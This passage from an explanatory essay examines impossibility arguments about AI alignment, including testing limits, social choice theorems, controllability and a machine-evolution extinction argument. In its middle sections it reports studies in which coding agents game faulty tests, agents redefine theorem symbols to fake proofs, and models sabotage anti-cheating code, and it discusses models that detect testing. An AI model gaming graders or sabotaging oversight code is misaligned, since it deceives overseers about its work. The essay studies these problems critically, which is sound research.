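People may also be poor judges of what is simple for a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's riddle with the discovery that image-recognition networks can rely on patterns too fine for people to notice. Goodman thought people prefer "green" to "grue" only because "green" is entrenched in their habits of classification. A network has a different history and may default to different categories, including some that match human ones in every test but differ from them afterward.

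### Checkers that can look inside

The first step of Arvan's argument limits researchers to observation. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, presents a theorem with a similar limit built in. It concerns procedures that examine a system and either certify it as aligned or reject it. Agarwal wants such a checker to have three properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
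- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: it finishes in a reasonable time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters.

Agarwal presents a trilemma much like Gumbau Mezquita's, arguing that a checker can have any two of these properties but never all three. For instance, a checker that certifies everything is complete and very fast. Part of the argument is that the computation is difficult, which Agarwal supports with Rice's theorem and the result about networks by Katz and colleagues. The other part, Agarwal's second theorem, concerns evidence.

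Tests can fail to distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one even when the systems have only one parameter. For example, a system might receive a number between 0 and 1 and answer yes if the number is above its threshold. It counts as aligned if it says yes to at least 95 per cent of the numbers, so a system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not. If a tester asks each system about 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both say yes all nine times. A checker that relies only on these answers must therefore give them the same verdict. If it certifies both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete.

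The tester could have separated the two systems with a single question about 0.05, because the one with threshold 0.04 says yes and the other says no. Agarwal's general result avoids this problem by setting the standard only after the tester has picked the questions. Nine questions, however they are spaced, leave a gap at least a tenth of the range wide. If the standard falls in the middle of that gap, a sound checker has to reject every aligned system in half of it. This fairly describes developers who don't know which inputs are dangerous, but not those who know exactly what standard they are checking.

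A checker that can read the parameter avoids this difficulty. It compares 0.04 with 0.05 and gives the right verdict every time, almost instantly. It is therefore sound, complete and tractable, so the second theorem is false for such a checker. Under Agarwal's definition, the checker receives the system itself, including its parameters, but the proof assumes that the checker has access only to the system's answers.

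Agarwal's own experiment uses a checker that examines a network's internal calculations. The network had two inputs and 32 hidden nodes, and the checker tried to prove that its output stayed at or above 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method, interval bound propagation, carries a whole range of inputs through the network's arithmetic at once. It certified areas covering up to 49 per cent of the region, each containing infinitely many inputs. The results for larger areas were inconclusive, which Agarwal takes as confirmation of the second theorem. But the network had got about 5 per cent of its test points wrong, so its output may not have stayed at or above 0.5 over the whole region.

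Agarwal also holds that limited evidence would remain a barrier even if the hard computational problems turned out to be easy. This is true for a checker that can only question the system, but for one that can read the system's parameters, the only remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required.

That obstacle is enormous for a language model, because researchers can easily read its billions of parameters but struggle to understand them. Research on how to understand them is called mechanistic interpretability. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that it can uncover the causes of failures, including deceptive reasoning. For example, researchers can alter one part of a network's activity and see how the output changes. This could distinguish between goals that are consistent with the same record of behavior. A model that will start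 lying on a certain date must contain something that tracks the date, and researchers who found it would not have to wait until then to discover the problem.

Arvan replies that research on a model's internals also covers only a tiny share of the situations the model might face. This is true of most current methods, because researchers record a network's activity while it responds to particular inputs. But the parameters stay the same whatever the input, so researchers who find a mechanism in them can learn something about how the model would respond to inputs nobody has tried.

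The more serious doubt is whether the methods work well enough. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) write in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI behaves, and that Google DeepMind made this research a lower priority in March 2025. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* recommends combining inspection of a system's internals with severe tests of its behaviour in many settings. That seems sensible, since neither kind of evidence is strong enough alone.

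### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a system fails once in every thousand uses. Its chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5 per cent, and a system that fails more often has an even smaller chance. When a system passes all 3,000, statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. After any large number of tests without a failure, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

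A failure rate of 0.1 per cent means a million failures in a billion uses. That is acceptable if the failures are clumsy sentences. Yao suggests that society will demand a rate of one in a billion or less for systems with a very high impact, and calculates that even at one in a billion, a system making a thousand decisions a second would fail every eleven or twelve days. Establishing that rate by testing alone would take about three billion consecutive tests without a failure.

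Rare situations are the hardest to cover. Suppose one request in five thousand gives an assistant the chance to cancel somebody's health insurance, and the assistant cancels it every time. There is a 55 per cent chance that none of the 3,000 tests includes such a request. The statisticians' limit would still be correct, because the true failure rate, 0.02 per cent, is well below it. But the assistant would cancel 200,000 policies in a billion requests.

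All these figures hold only if the tests are a random sample of the system's actual uses. The tests aren't a random sample if some users look for inputs that make the system fail, or if the system's owners later connect it to tools it didn't have in the laboratory. Arvan notes that no safety test has put a language model in real control of critical infrastructure, so researchers have to simulate this and hope the results carry over. If a model can detect when it is being tested, three billion tests without a failure show only how it behaves in tests.

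### Whether good conduct carries over

Researchers can measure whether behaviour in one setting predicts behaviour in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI agents that write code. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents, each a separate run of one of six commercial models. About 16,000 were runs of a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

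Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent passed it, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

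When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A developer who tested only solitary agents would therefore have underestimated the rate of cheating among agents who saw a cheat accepted more than tenfold.

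Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards.

Cheating also carried over unevenly. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32 per cent for agents who had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

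It is less clear what the agents' goals were. They may have wanted to pass by any means and learned a method from the record. Or they may have wanted to do what their supervisors wanted, and taken the word "accepted" to mean that nobody cared about the rule. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector of patterns in a network's activity, to recognise when a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (having explicit permission), agents who saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents who saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This slightly favours the idea that the label acted as permission, but the margins of error overlap.

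One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent. The cases also involved a small set of similar problems, and Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

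Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Agents can also start cheating on their own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents assigned to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean. One discovered that the grader let it change what a theorem's symbols meant, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform saved the fraudulent proofs in a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

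Training can make such changes last beyond a single conversation. In a 2025 study that Vaid cites, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training, for instance by making a program quit early and report success. When such a model was given a research project to work on, it tried to sabotage code meant to prevent cheating. Ordinary safety training made the models behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved when they worked as agents, so testing them only in chat would have missed the problem. The researchers found it in a laboratory because they also tested the models as agents, which counts against Arvan's claim that no research can reveal whether a model will misbehave until it is too late to prevent it.

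## Whether there is one set of human values to align with

Developers can test whether a system has the right goals only if they know which goals are right. They usually plan to learn this from people, by watching what they do or by asking raters to compare a model's answers. Several impossibility results cast doubt on this plan. According to one, nobody can work out what a person wants from their behavior alone. According to others, there is no satisfactory way to combine what many people want.

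### What a lost game shows

A grandfather loses at chess to his eight-year-old granddaughter after leaving his queen where she can take it. We can't tell from his moves whether he wanted to win and played badly or wanted her to win and played well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this ambiguity formally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by scoring every action in every situation. The planner, p, is the way the person turns wants into actions, including their biases and mistakes. The person's behavior, π, is what the planner produces from the reward function, so p(R) = π. An observer sees π and tries to infer R. But for any R, some planner yields π, namely the one that ignores R and produces π regardless. The grandfather's moves are therefore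 consistent with a wish to win, a wish to lose, or any other wish.

Watching him play somebody else doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation. If he usually beats strangers, that seems to show that he can play and let the child win. But it also fits a man who wants to lose to strangers and is so bad at getting what he wants that he keeps winning. In general, if we reverse everything we think a person wants, and also assume that the person acts against those reversed wants, we predict the same behavior.

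Simplicity counted against the hypothesis that a model will be honest until 2030 and then lie, but it doesn't explain why nobody believes the story about the man who longs to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A programmer can turn any account of a person into its opposite by adding two minus signs, so the two accounts are almost equally complex.

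Some absurd accounts are close to the simplest possible, such as that the grandfather wants nothing and simply makes these moves, or that he always wants to do exactly what he is doing. Each needs little more than a description of his conduct, which any account that predicts his conduct must contain. A sensible account probably has to contain more, such as how strongly each bias affects him. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is longer, since a proof would need an exact definition of "sensible". But the two minus signs are enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell a person's wants from their opposites.

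### What people know about each other

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, despite their theorem, an observer can infer people's preferences after adding assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and often agree.

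In the grandfather's case, ordinary knowledge supplies plenty of clues. Grandparents like to see children happy, he smiled when she took the queen, and a man who beats strangers at chess doesn't usually overlook a child's attack on his queen. Each clue depends on an assumption, for instance that a smile expresses pleasure, but none of the assumptions is controversial. Language models could learn them from the vast amount of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour.

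This doesn't refute the theorem, because writing is conduct too. The grandfather may write "I let her win" in a letter, but a man who wanted the opposite might have written the same words. A developer who learns from such letters assumes that people mostly mean what they say, though it is hard to see how anyone could deal with other people without assuming that.

So the theorem rules out learning preferences without any assumptions, but no developer needs to do that. A more practical worry is that the ordinary assumptions are too rough. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. Ordinary judgment may be good enough to tell whether the grandfather lost the game on purpose, but not what he would want done with his savings if he developed dementia.

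Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a more precise assumption called resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. On this assumption, falling into a trap five moves deep is an ordinary mistake, because looking that far ahead takes effort. Leaving the queen to be taken at once is a strange mistake for a strong player. The man who longs to lose looks stranger still, since he puts much thought into reliably getting what he doesn't want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that the assumption may avoid the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann thought a related idea would be extremely difficult to apply in practice.

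Evidence from inside a person's head could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who is playing very confidently. If she judged her chances by her cards, she expected to win and wanted his money, but if she judged them by Bob's manner, she expected to lose and wanted to flatter him by losing. A scientist who could follow her reasoning would know which, but would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards. Researchers who look for goals inside a neural network face the same difficulty.

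Armstrong and Mindermann also define something close to manipulation. A machine overrides people's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own choices serve those preferences badly. By this definition, an advertisement that gets a man to buy something he never wanted overrides his preferences, whereas a cruder system would treat the purchase as proof that he wanted it. They admit that the definition has no neutral starting point. A machine that merely fails to make the man perfectly rational also counts as overriding his preferences, and the definition leaves out his right to run his own life.

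### Majorities that go in circles

Even if developers knew exactly what each person wants, they would still have to decide what a system should do when people want different things. Suppose three groups of equal size disagree about what an AI assistant should do when its user wants help overcharging a flatmate. The assistant could help without comment (A), warn the user and then help (B), or refuse (C).

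| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Group 3 wants the assistant to refuse, but thinks that helping after a warning is hypocritical and therefore worse than helping quietly. All three rankings are reasonable enough. Yet two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the developers choose, two-thirds of the people would prefer one particular alternative. If the developers hold a vote between two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

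In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. His theorem is about rules that take everybody's ranking of three or more options, whatever those rankings may be, and produce a ranking for the group. He set four conditions:

1. Consensus: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
2. Independence: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on what they think of C.
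3. Transitivity: if the group ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
4. No dictator: there is no single person whose preferences the group always follows.

No rule meets all four. Majority voting breaks transitivity, as the flatmate example shows. A points system avoids cycles but breaks independence. Suppose a first choice earns two points and a second choice one. If three people rank A-B-C and two rank B-C-A, B wins with seven points to A's six. If those two then switch to B-A-C, A wins by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

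Arrow's theorem has much the same form as the general-test claim. It proves that every rule breaks one of the conditions under some possible pattern of opinion, but leaves open whether people's actual opinions form such a pattern. If group 3 had ranked the options C-B-A, warning the user and then helping would have beaten both alternatives. A survey could show whether majority views about AI really form a cycle.

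Developers can also ask how strong each preference is, which a ranking doesn't record. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, pointed out that Arrow's theorem assumes one person's preferences can't be compared with another's, a restriction that may not apply to AI systems. Suppose each group scores the options out of ten, in line with the rankings above.

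| | A: help | B: warn, then help | C: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 21 | 12 |

Now B wins easily, because the people who prefer A to B do so only slightly. But this requires assuming that one group's ten means the same as another's. People can also gain by exaggerating. If group 1 pretends to hate B and gives it zero, B's total drops to 12 and group 1 gets its first choice.

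*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows what a developer can do with richer information. If each person's benefit from a decision is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, the developer can calculate which behaviour brings the greatest total benefit while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Without those limits, the largest total may come from sacrificing somebody. The paper applies the method to real people's preferences about matters such as who should get a donated kidney.

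The assistant could instead pick one of the three options at random. Each group would then have an equal chance of getting its way, and nobody would gain power by setting the order of the votes. But two-thirds of the people would still prefer a different option, and whether a flatmate gets overcharged shouldn't depend on chance.

### Raters as voters

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to the training of language models on human feedback, treating the raters as voters and the model's responses as candidates. The theorem applies even to a perfectly representative group of raters, so Mishra's argument doesn't depend on the common criticism that raters are unlike the people who use the models.

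In one of Mishra's examples, 30 per cent of raters rank three responses A-B-C, 45 per cent rank them B-C-A and 25 per cent rank them C-A-B. If only first choices count, B wins. If the developer drops C, which has the fewest first choices, and counts again, A beats B by 55 per cent to 45. Two companies whose raters gave identical rankings could therefore train their models to behave differently by using different counting rules. Mishra recommends that companies publish the rule they use. OpenAI, for example, did not do so at the time.

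In practice, training often involves no explicit vote. A common method gives each response a single score and adjusts the scores so that responses raters prefer more often score higher. In the flatmate example, this method would give all three options the same score, because each wins one comparison by two to one and loses another by the same margin. The scores would also be equal if every rater had tossed a coin, so the method treats strong disagreement the same as indifference.

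The analogy with voting has limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that raters usually judge something narrow, such as how well a response follows the user's instructions. People who want different things may still agree on how well it does so, just as supporters of rival teams can agree that a goal was offside. Arrow's theorem is less of a problem when raters apply a common standard.

A company can't ask everyone, so it must also generalise from the raters it has. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) studies what we can infer about a whole population from a sample of people and issues. It finds encouraging results but also further impossibility theorems, so better sampling won't remove the need to choose between conditions.

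Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about individual rights. Sen thought that if you want pink walls in your own house, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. He proved that rights of this kind can conflict with a unanimous preference.

In an example adapted from Sen, an assistant knows a filthy joke and can tell it to Prude, to Lewd or to nobody. Prude would most like it to tell nobody, but would rather hear the joke himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to hear it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. If each man has the right to decide whether he hears the joke, Prude's preference makes telling nobody better than telling Prude, and Lewd's makes telling Lewd better than telling nobody. The assistant should therefore tell Lewd, even though both men would rather it told Prude.

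Mishra concludes that an AI system trained by democratic feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This is stronger than Sen's result, which is that rights and unanimity conflict for *some* combinations of preferences. Mishra's own example, about three statements on a political party, contains no conflict, since the rights in it put the statements in a consistent order. Prude and Lewd do face a conflict, because each cares so much about what the other hears. One way to resolve it is to respect each man's right and ignore his wishes about the other's jokes. This means refusing something that both of them want, which most people would probably accept here.

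The theorem also assumes one outcome for everybody, whereas an assistant can treat Prude and Lewd differently in separate conversations. Mishra therefore recommends aligning systems with the preferences of particular groups of users. An assistant that serves one user doesn't need a collective decision about which jokes that user should like. It still needs limits to protect other people, such as the flatmate, and those limits have to come from somewhere other than the user. But people need to agree on far less to set limits than to choose everything an assistant does.

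### Principles that lead in a circle

A single thoughtful person can run into a cycle too. Eckersley took his examples from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One is a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Imagine a million people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100 on a scale where any life above zero is worth living.

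1. Make all of them slightly better off, and add an enormous number of people with a welfare of 1. Nobody has lost anything and the new lives are worth living, so the result seems no worse.
2. Now level everyone to a welfare of 2. If the added group is large enough, this seems at least as good, because the inequality has gone and nearly everybody has gained.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.
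4. The result is a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and the million excellent lives we started with seem at least as good as that.

The first three steps imply that the vast population is better than the original million, and the fourth implies that it is not. Any complete and consistent ranking of populations must therefore violate at least one of the four principles behind the steps.

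Few AI systems will ever choose between populations like these, but Eckersley argues that similar tensions are already present in smaller decisions. One example is software that helps a hospital divide doctors' time between patients in ways that affect how long and how well the patients live, and whether they have children. Learning from human feedback doesn't remove the tension. If the training produces a single score for every outcome, the scores form a complete ranking, and the theorem applies to it.

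He solves this by giving up completeness and leaving some outcomes unranked, as Thornley does for the shutdown problem. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in such a cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would form a chain that determined it.

A system could also assign probabilities to which outcome is better. If four principles form a cycle, every possible ranking violates at least one of them. Their chances of being violated therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so at least one principle has a chance of 25 per cent or more. With *n* principles, the figure is one in *n*.

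A system that can't compare its options still has to do something. Eckersley suggests that it might wait, ask a person, look for a better option, or choose at random among the options with a good enough chance of being best. He admits that none of these is ideal, and waiting is itself a decision if two patients need the same bed tonight.

Eckersley also hoped that uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. He conjectured that an agent certain of its goals will nearly always try to disempower others, while an uncertain agent will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of goals. He offered no proof, and the claim about uncertain agents looks doubtful, because an agent unsure whether to promote art or science could do more of either if it took everyone's money.

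The theorem shows that nobody can satisfy all four principles, including the people whose values the system is supposed to share. A person who thinks hard about the cycle has to give up one of the principles or live with some uncertainty. A system that did the same could be perfectly aligned with that person. Eckersley's worry is better put as a worry about systems that settle the matter more confidently than people do.

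### The cost of reaching agreement

Agreement may be possible but take too long. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi asked how much communication people and AI systems would need to reach agreement, and he published the developed theory as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different information and initial beliefs. They exchange messages about M objectives until, with high probability, their estimates of how well each objective is met differ by at most a small amount, ε.

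Nayebi proves that in the worst case, N agents with M objectives must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε). Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The proof applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, so more intelligence would not remove this requirement.

With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of about one in a thousand, the formula gives roughly 100 million bits if the constant of proportionality is one. That is about 12 megabytes, or a few photographs. The number of bits becomes unmanageable when there are far more objectives. A hundred yes-or-no facts can describe about 10^30 different situations, and if each needed its own objective, nobody could ever finish.

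Nayebi proves that some sets of objectives are intractable to communicate by any method, using examples constructed for the proof. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is intractable follows only if human values resemble those examples. Human values seem to have much more structure, since one principle, such as keeping promises, covers many situations.

The paper also proves that agreement is always reachable in the model, and gives a procedure for reaching it. For agents with limited computing power, the guarantee is very weak, because even with two agents, a single objective and generous tolerances, the bound on the number of steps is far greater than the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper limit for one procedure, so a faster one may exist. A separate result shows that methods that rely on random sampling can need exponentially many samples to find a rare danger,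 which is a more general version of the problem with 3,000 clean tests.

Agreement in this model is also narrower than agreement about values, because each objective is one function that all the agents are trying to estimate. If Ann wants the window open and Ben wants it shut, enough messages will bring them to agree on how strongly each of them feels, but they will still have to decide whether to open it. Nayebi's theorem is about how much communication it takes to find out what people want. Combining those preferences is a later step, which Arrow's theorem addresses.

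Nayebi thinks alignment is "tractable in principle" if developers concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety and choose a small set of objectives that people can agree on. However, the agreement would not protect values left out of that set.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that many of these difficulties come from treating preferences as the thing to align with. Even one person's preferences may be incomplete. For example, someone may be unable to rank staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, against moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Preferences also change as people learn, grow older or take up a new way of life, and a system that serves a person's current preferences may shape their later ones.

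They propose aligning each system with norms suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake. Learning a score from people's preferences would still be fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality. A general assistant would instead follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Society would have many systems with different norms, and nobody would have to add up everyone's preferences.

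People who disagree about values can agree much more easily on how an AI should behave in a particular role. A Catholic and an atheist can agree that a good maths tutor explains mistakes patiently and doesn't do the homework, though they have different reasons for caring about children. This approach resembles Gabriel's search for fair principles, but applies to one role at a time.

But disputes about values reappear as disputes about roles. People who disagree about contraception also disagree about whether a good pharmacist may refuse to sell it. If they rank the possible norms and look for a rule to combine the rankings, Arrow's theorem applies again. Negotiation avoids the theorem only because it can end without agreement, in which case the developer or the law has to choose the norm. A superintelligence would raise a further problem, because no human has held a comparable role and there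 is no settled idea of how to perform it well.

Role norms therefore reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. Whether the remaining disagreement makes alignment impossible depends on how much alignment requires. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system trained on human feedback can simultaneously represent diverse values closely, remain practical to train, and withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), classifies Arrow's theorem and the impossibility theorems of population ethics as trade-offs. A trade-off theorem shows that several goals can't all be met together, but giving up one may make the rest achievable.

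Value alignment requires only values that are right, or that people could justifiably accept, and people often accept decisions that go against them. So an aligned system doesn't have to satisfy every preference of every person. No theorem is needed to show that this would be impossible, since two people may both want the last hospital bed. Parliaments and courts govern people who disagree, even though the same theorems apply to them as to AI developers.

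People who lose a vote accept the result partly because they may win the next one. A very powerful AI system that made today's compromise permanent would take that reason away, even if the compromise had been fair when people made it.

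## Whether control can last, and who must prove what

People can revise a compromise about values only while they control the system that carries it out. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks they cannot keep that control over a superintelligence. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that people can be in charge of such a system or safe from it, but never fully both.

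### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do for a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, in the middle of the motorway | Safety |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder | A little control |
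| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop | More control, since the guess may be wrong |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise | Control |

He concludes that humanity "is either protected or respected, but not both". He is right if he means perfect protection and perfect respect, because a passenger can order a self-driving car to do something dangerous, and the car must then either obey or keep everyone safe. But a taxi driver who refuses to mount the pavement for a drunk passenger is also not under the passenger's full control, and the passenger still decides where to go.

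Yampolskiy accepts that some balance between control and safety could give people a very useful system with limited risk. He rejects such a balance for superintelligence because he thinks safety can't be partial when human survival is at stake. But safety comes in degrees even then, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is much better than an even chance.

In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He objects that the people with those wishes would no longer be us. They might decide that nobody should have children, and an AI that acted on this would end the human race against the will of everyone alive. This is a fair warning about that proposal. Yampolskiy also argues that any superintelligent adviser must have different values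 from ours, because one with the same values would be of little use. That doesn't follow, since a doctor can share your wish to live and still be useful because she knows things about your heart that you don't.

Yampolskiy offers a paradox against explicit control, modelled on Gödel's theorem and the sentence "This sentence is false". Suppose someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it hasn't obeyed either. He concludes that the AI is out of control whatever it does.

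No soldier could obey the order "Disobey!" either, because nothing anyone could do would count as obeying it. But a recruit given that order will still march when told to march, and a designer can have the system reply that it can't follow such an order. The orders that matter for safety, such as "stop" and "switch off", contain no paradox, and the danger Thornley studied is that a system could follow them but won't. Designers do have to deal with conflicting orders. If a man tells his assistant never to buy him wine, and a week later tells it to buy some, it needs a rule about which order prevails. Any rule will leave one order unfulfilled, but that doesn't stop designers from building the assistant.

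Yampolskiy also argues that an AI must either serve malicious people or resist them, and that if it resists them, everyone else loses control of it too. But a lock can keep out burglars and still open for the householder, and an AI could likewise refuse all requests for help with nerve gas and still book people's train tickets.

He quotes a related argument that is harder to answer. Someone who obtained a copy of a provably safe AI could strip out the safety features and spread the altered version so widely that nobody could recall it. This shows that aligning one system isn't enough, though it doesn't show that alignment is impossible. People would also need good security, laws, and perhaps other AI systems to restrain the altered copies.

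Yampolskiy also draws evidence from control theory, the mathematics of making systems behave as intended. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But a regulator needs to model only what it regulates. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air.

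Ashby also showed that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfect, because it acts only after an error has appeared. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only after the room has cooled slightly. An error of half a degree is harmless, but the errors a thermostat misses would be a serious problem if they could multiply.

### Errors that breed

Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI risk, and Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, think that something like this would happen to machines that no longer needed people. Ellen's essay *The Control Problem* presents Landry's reasoning. It concerns AI that runs the mines, power stations and factories that make its own parts. Will Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets the argument out in steps that run roughly as follows:

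1. No system, however intelligent, can detect, predict and correct everything it causes.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore change in ways it did not foresee.
3. Some of these changes will make a part more inclined to grow and spread.
4. Natural selection favours parts that spread over parts that keep to the original goals.
5. Preventing this takes more control than any system of any kind can have.
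6. Parts that serve their own needs will therefore gradually replace the others.
7. The physical needs of machines are incompatible with those of living things.
8. Self-sustaining machines will have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. So the machines will eventually destroy all biological life, whatever values they started with.

This process doesn't require any intent to kill people. Petillo compares it to cancer, in which the immune system suppresses most abnormal cells but a few resist and kill the body they depend on. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years, partly because machines can copy code almost instantly and build hardware in days or months, whereas people take decades to grow up.

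The first four steps are plausible. Step 7 is too strong. Making computer chips requires temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but factories can keep both indoors. The needs of machines and people clash fatally only if the machines spread without limit, which depends on step 5.

Readers who replied to the two essays focused on the same step. One agreed that a superintelligence would make small errors, but saw no reason why they should accumulate. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by leaving safety margins and adding backups, and a more intelligent system should find this easier. A defender of the argument answered with the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. The example shows that good controls sometimes fail, but not that they must eventually fail everywhere.

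Another reader suggested safeguards so redundant that all of them would have to fail at once. Suppose the machines make a billion parts a year, and one in a thousand comes out altered in a way that would help it spread. Each part goes through four checks, each of which misses one altered part in a thousand. If the checks are independent, an altered part will get past all four about once in a million years.

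Ellen replied that redundancy works for aircraft software, which stays much the same, but not for machinery that keeps learning and so changes in ways its safeguards were never designed for. Gumbau Mezquita has a similar worry about systems that rewrite themselves. After such changes, the checks may share a blind spot. If one altered part in a million is of a kind that all four checks miss, one will get through every year. The best idea in the argument is Ellen's further point that checks select for whatever escapes them, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind to multiply. Anyone designing such machinery would have to take this seriously.

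Whether the altered parts take over still depends on how many copies of itself each one leaves, on average, before the system finds and removes it. If the average is 0.9, a thousand altered parts will almost certainly die out within a hundred generations, while at 1.1 they will grow to nearly 14 million in that time. Step 5 amounts to the claim that no possible system could keep the average below one for good.

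Petillo writes that proving step 5 is beyond the scope of his summary. In the discussion of his essay, a reader asked for a link to the proof and got a plea for patience with unfamiliar reasoning, but no proof. Elsewhere Ellen argues that evolution acts on all the effects that machines have, while control reaches only the few that the machines can measure and correct. That may be true, but control only has to reach enough effects to stop altered parts from multiplying. Ellen reports that someone who followed one of these exchanges found the claim "more asserted than proven", and that seems right.

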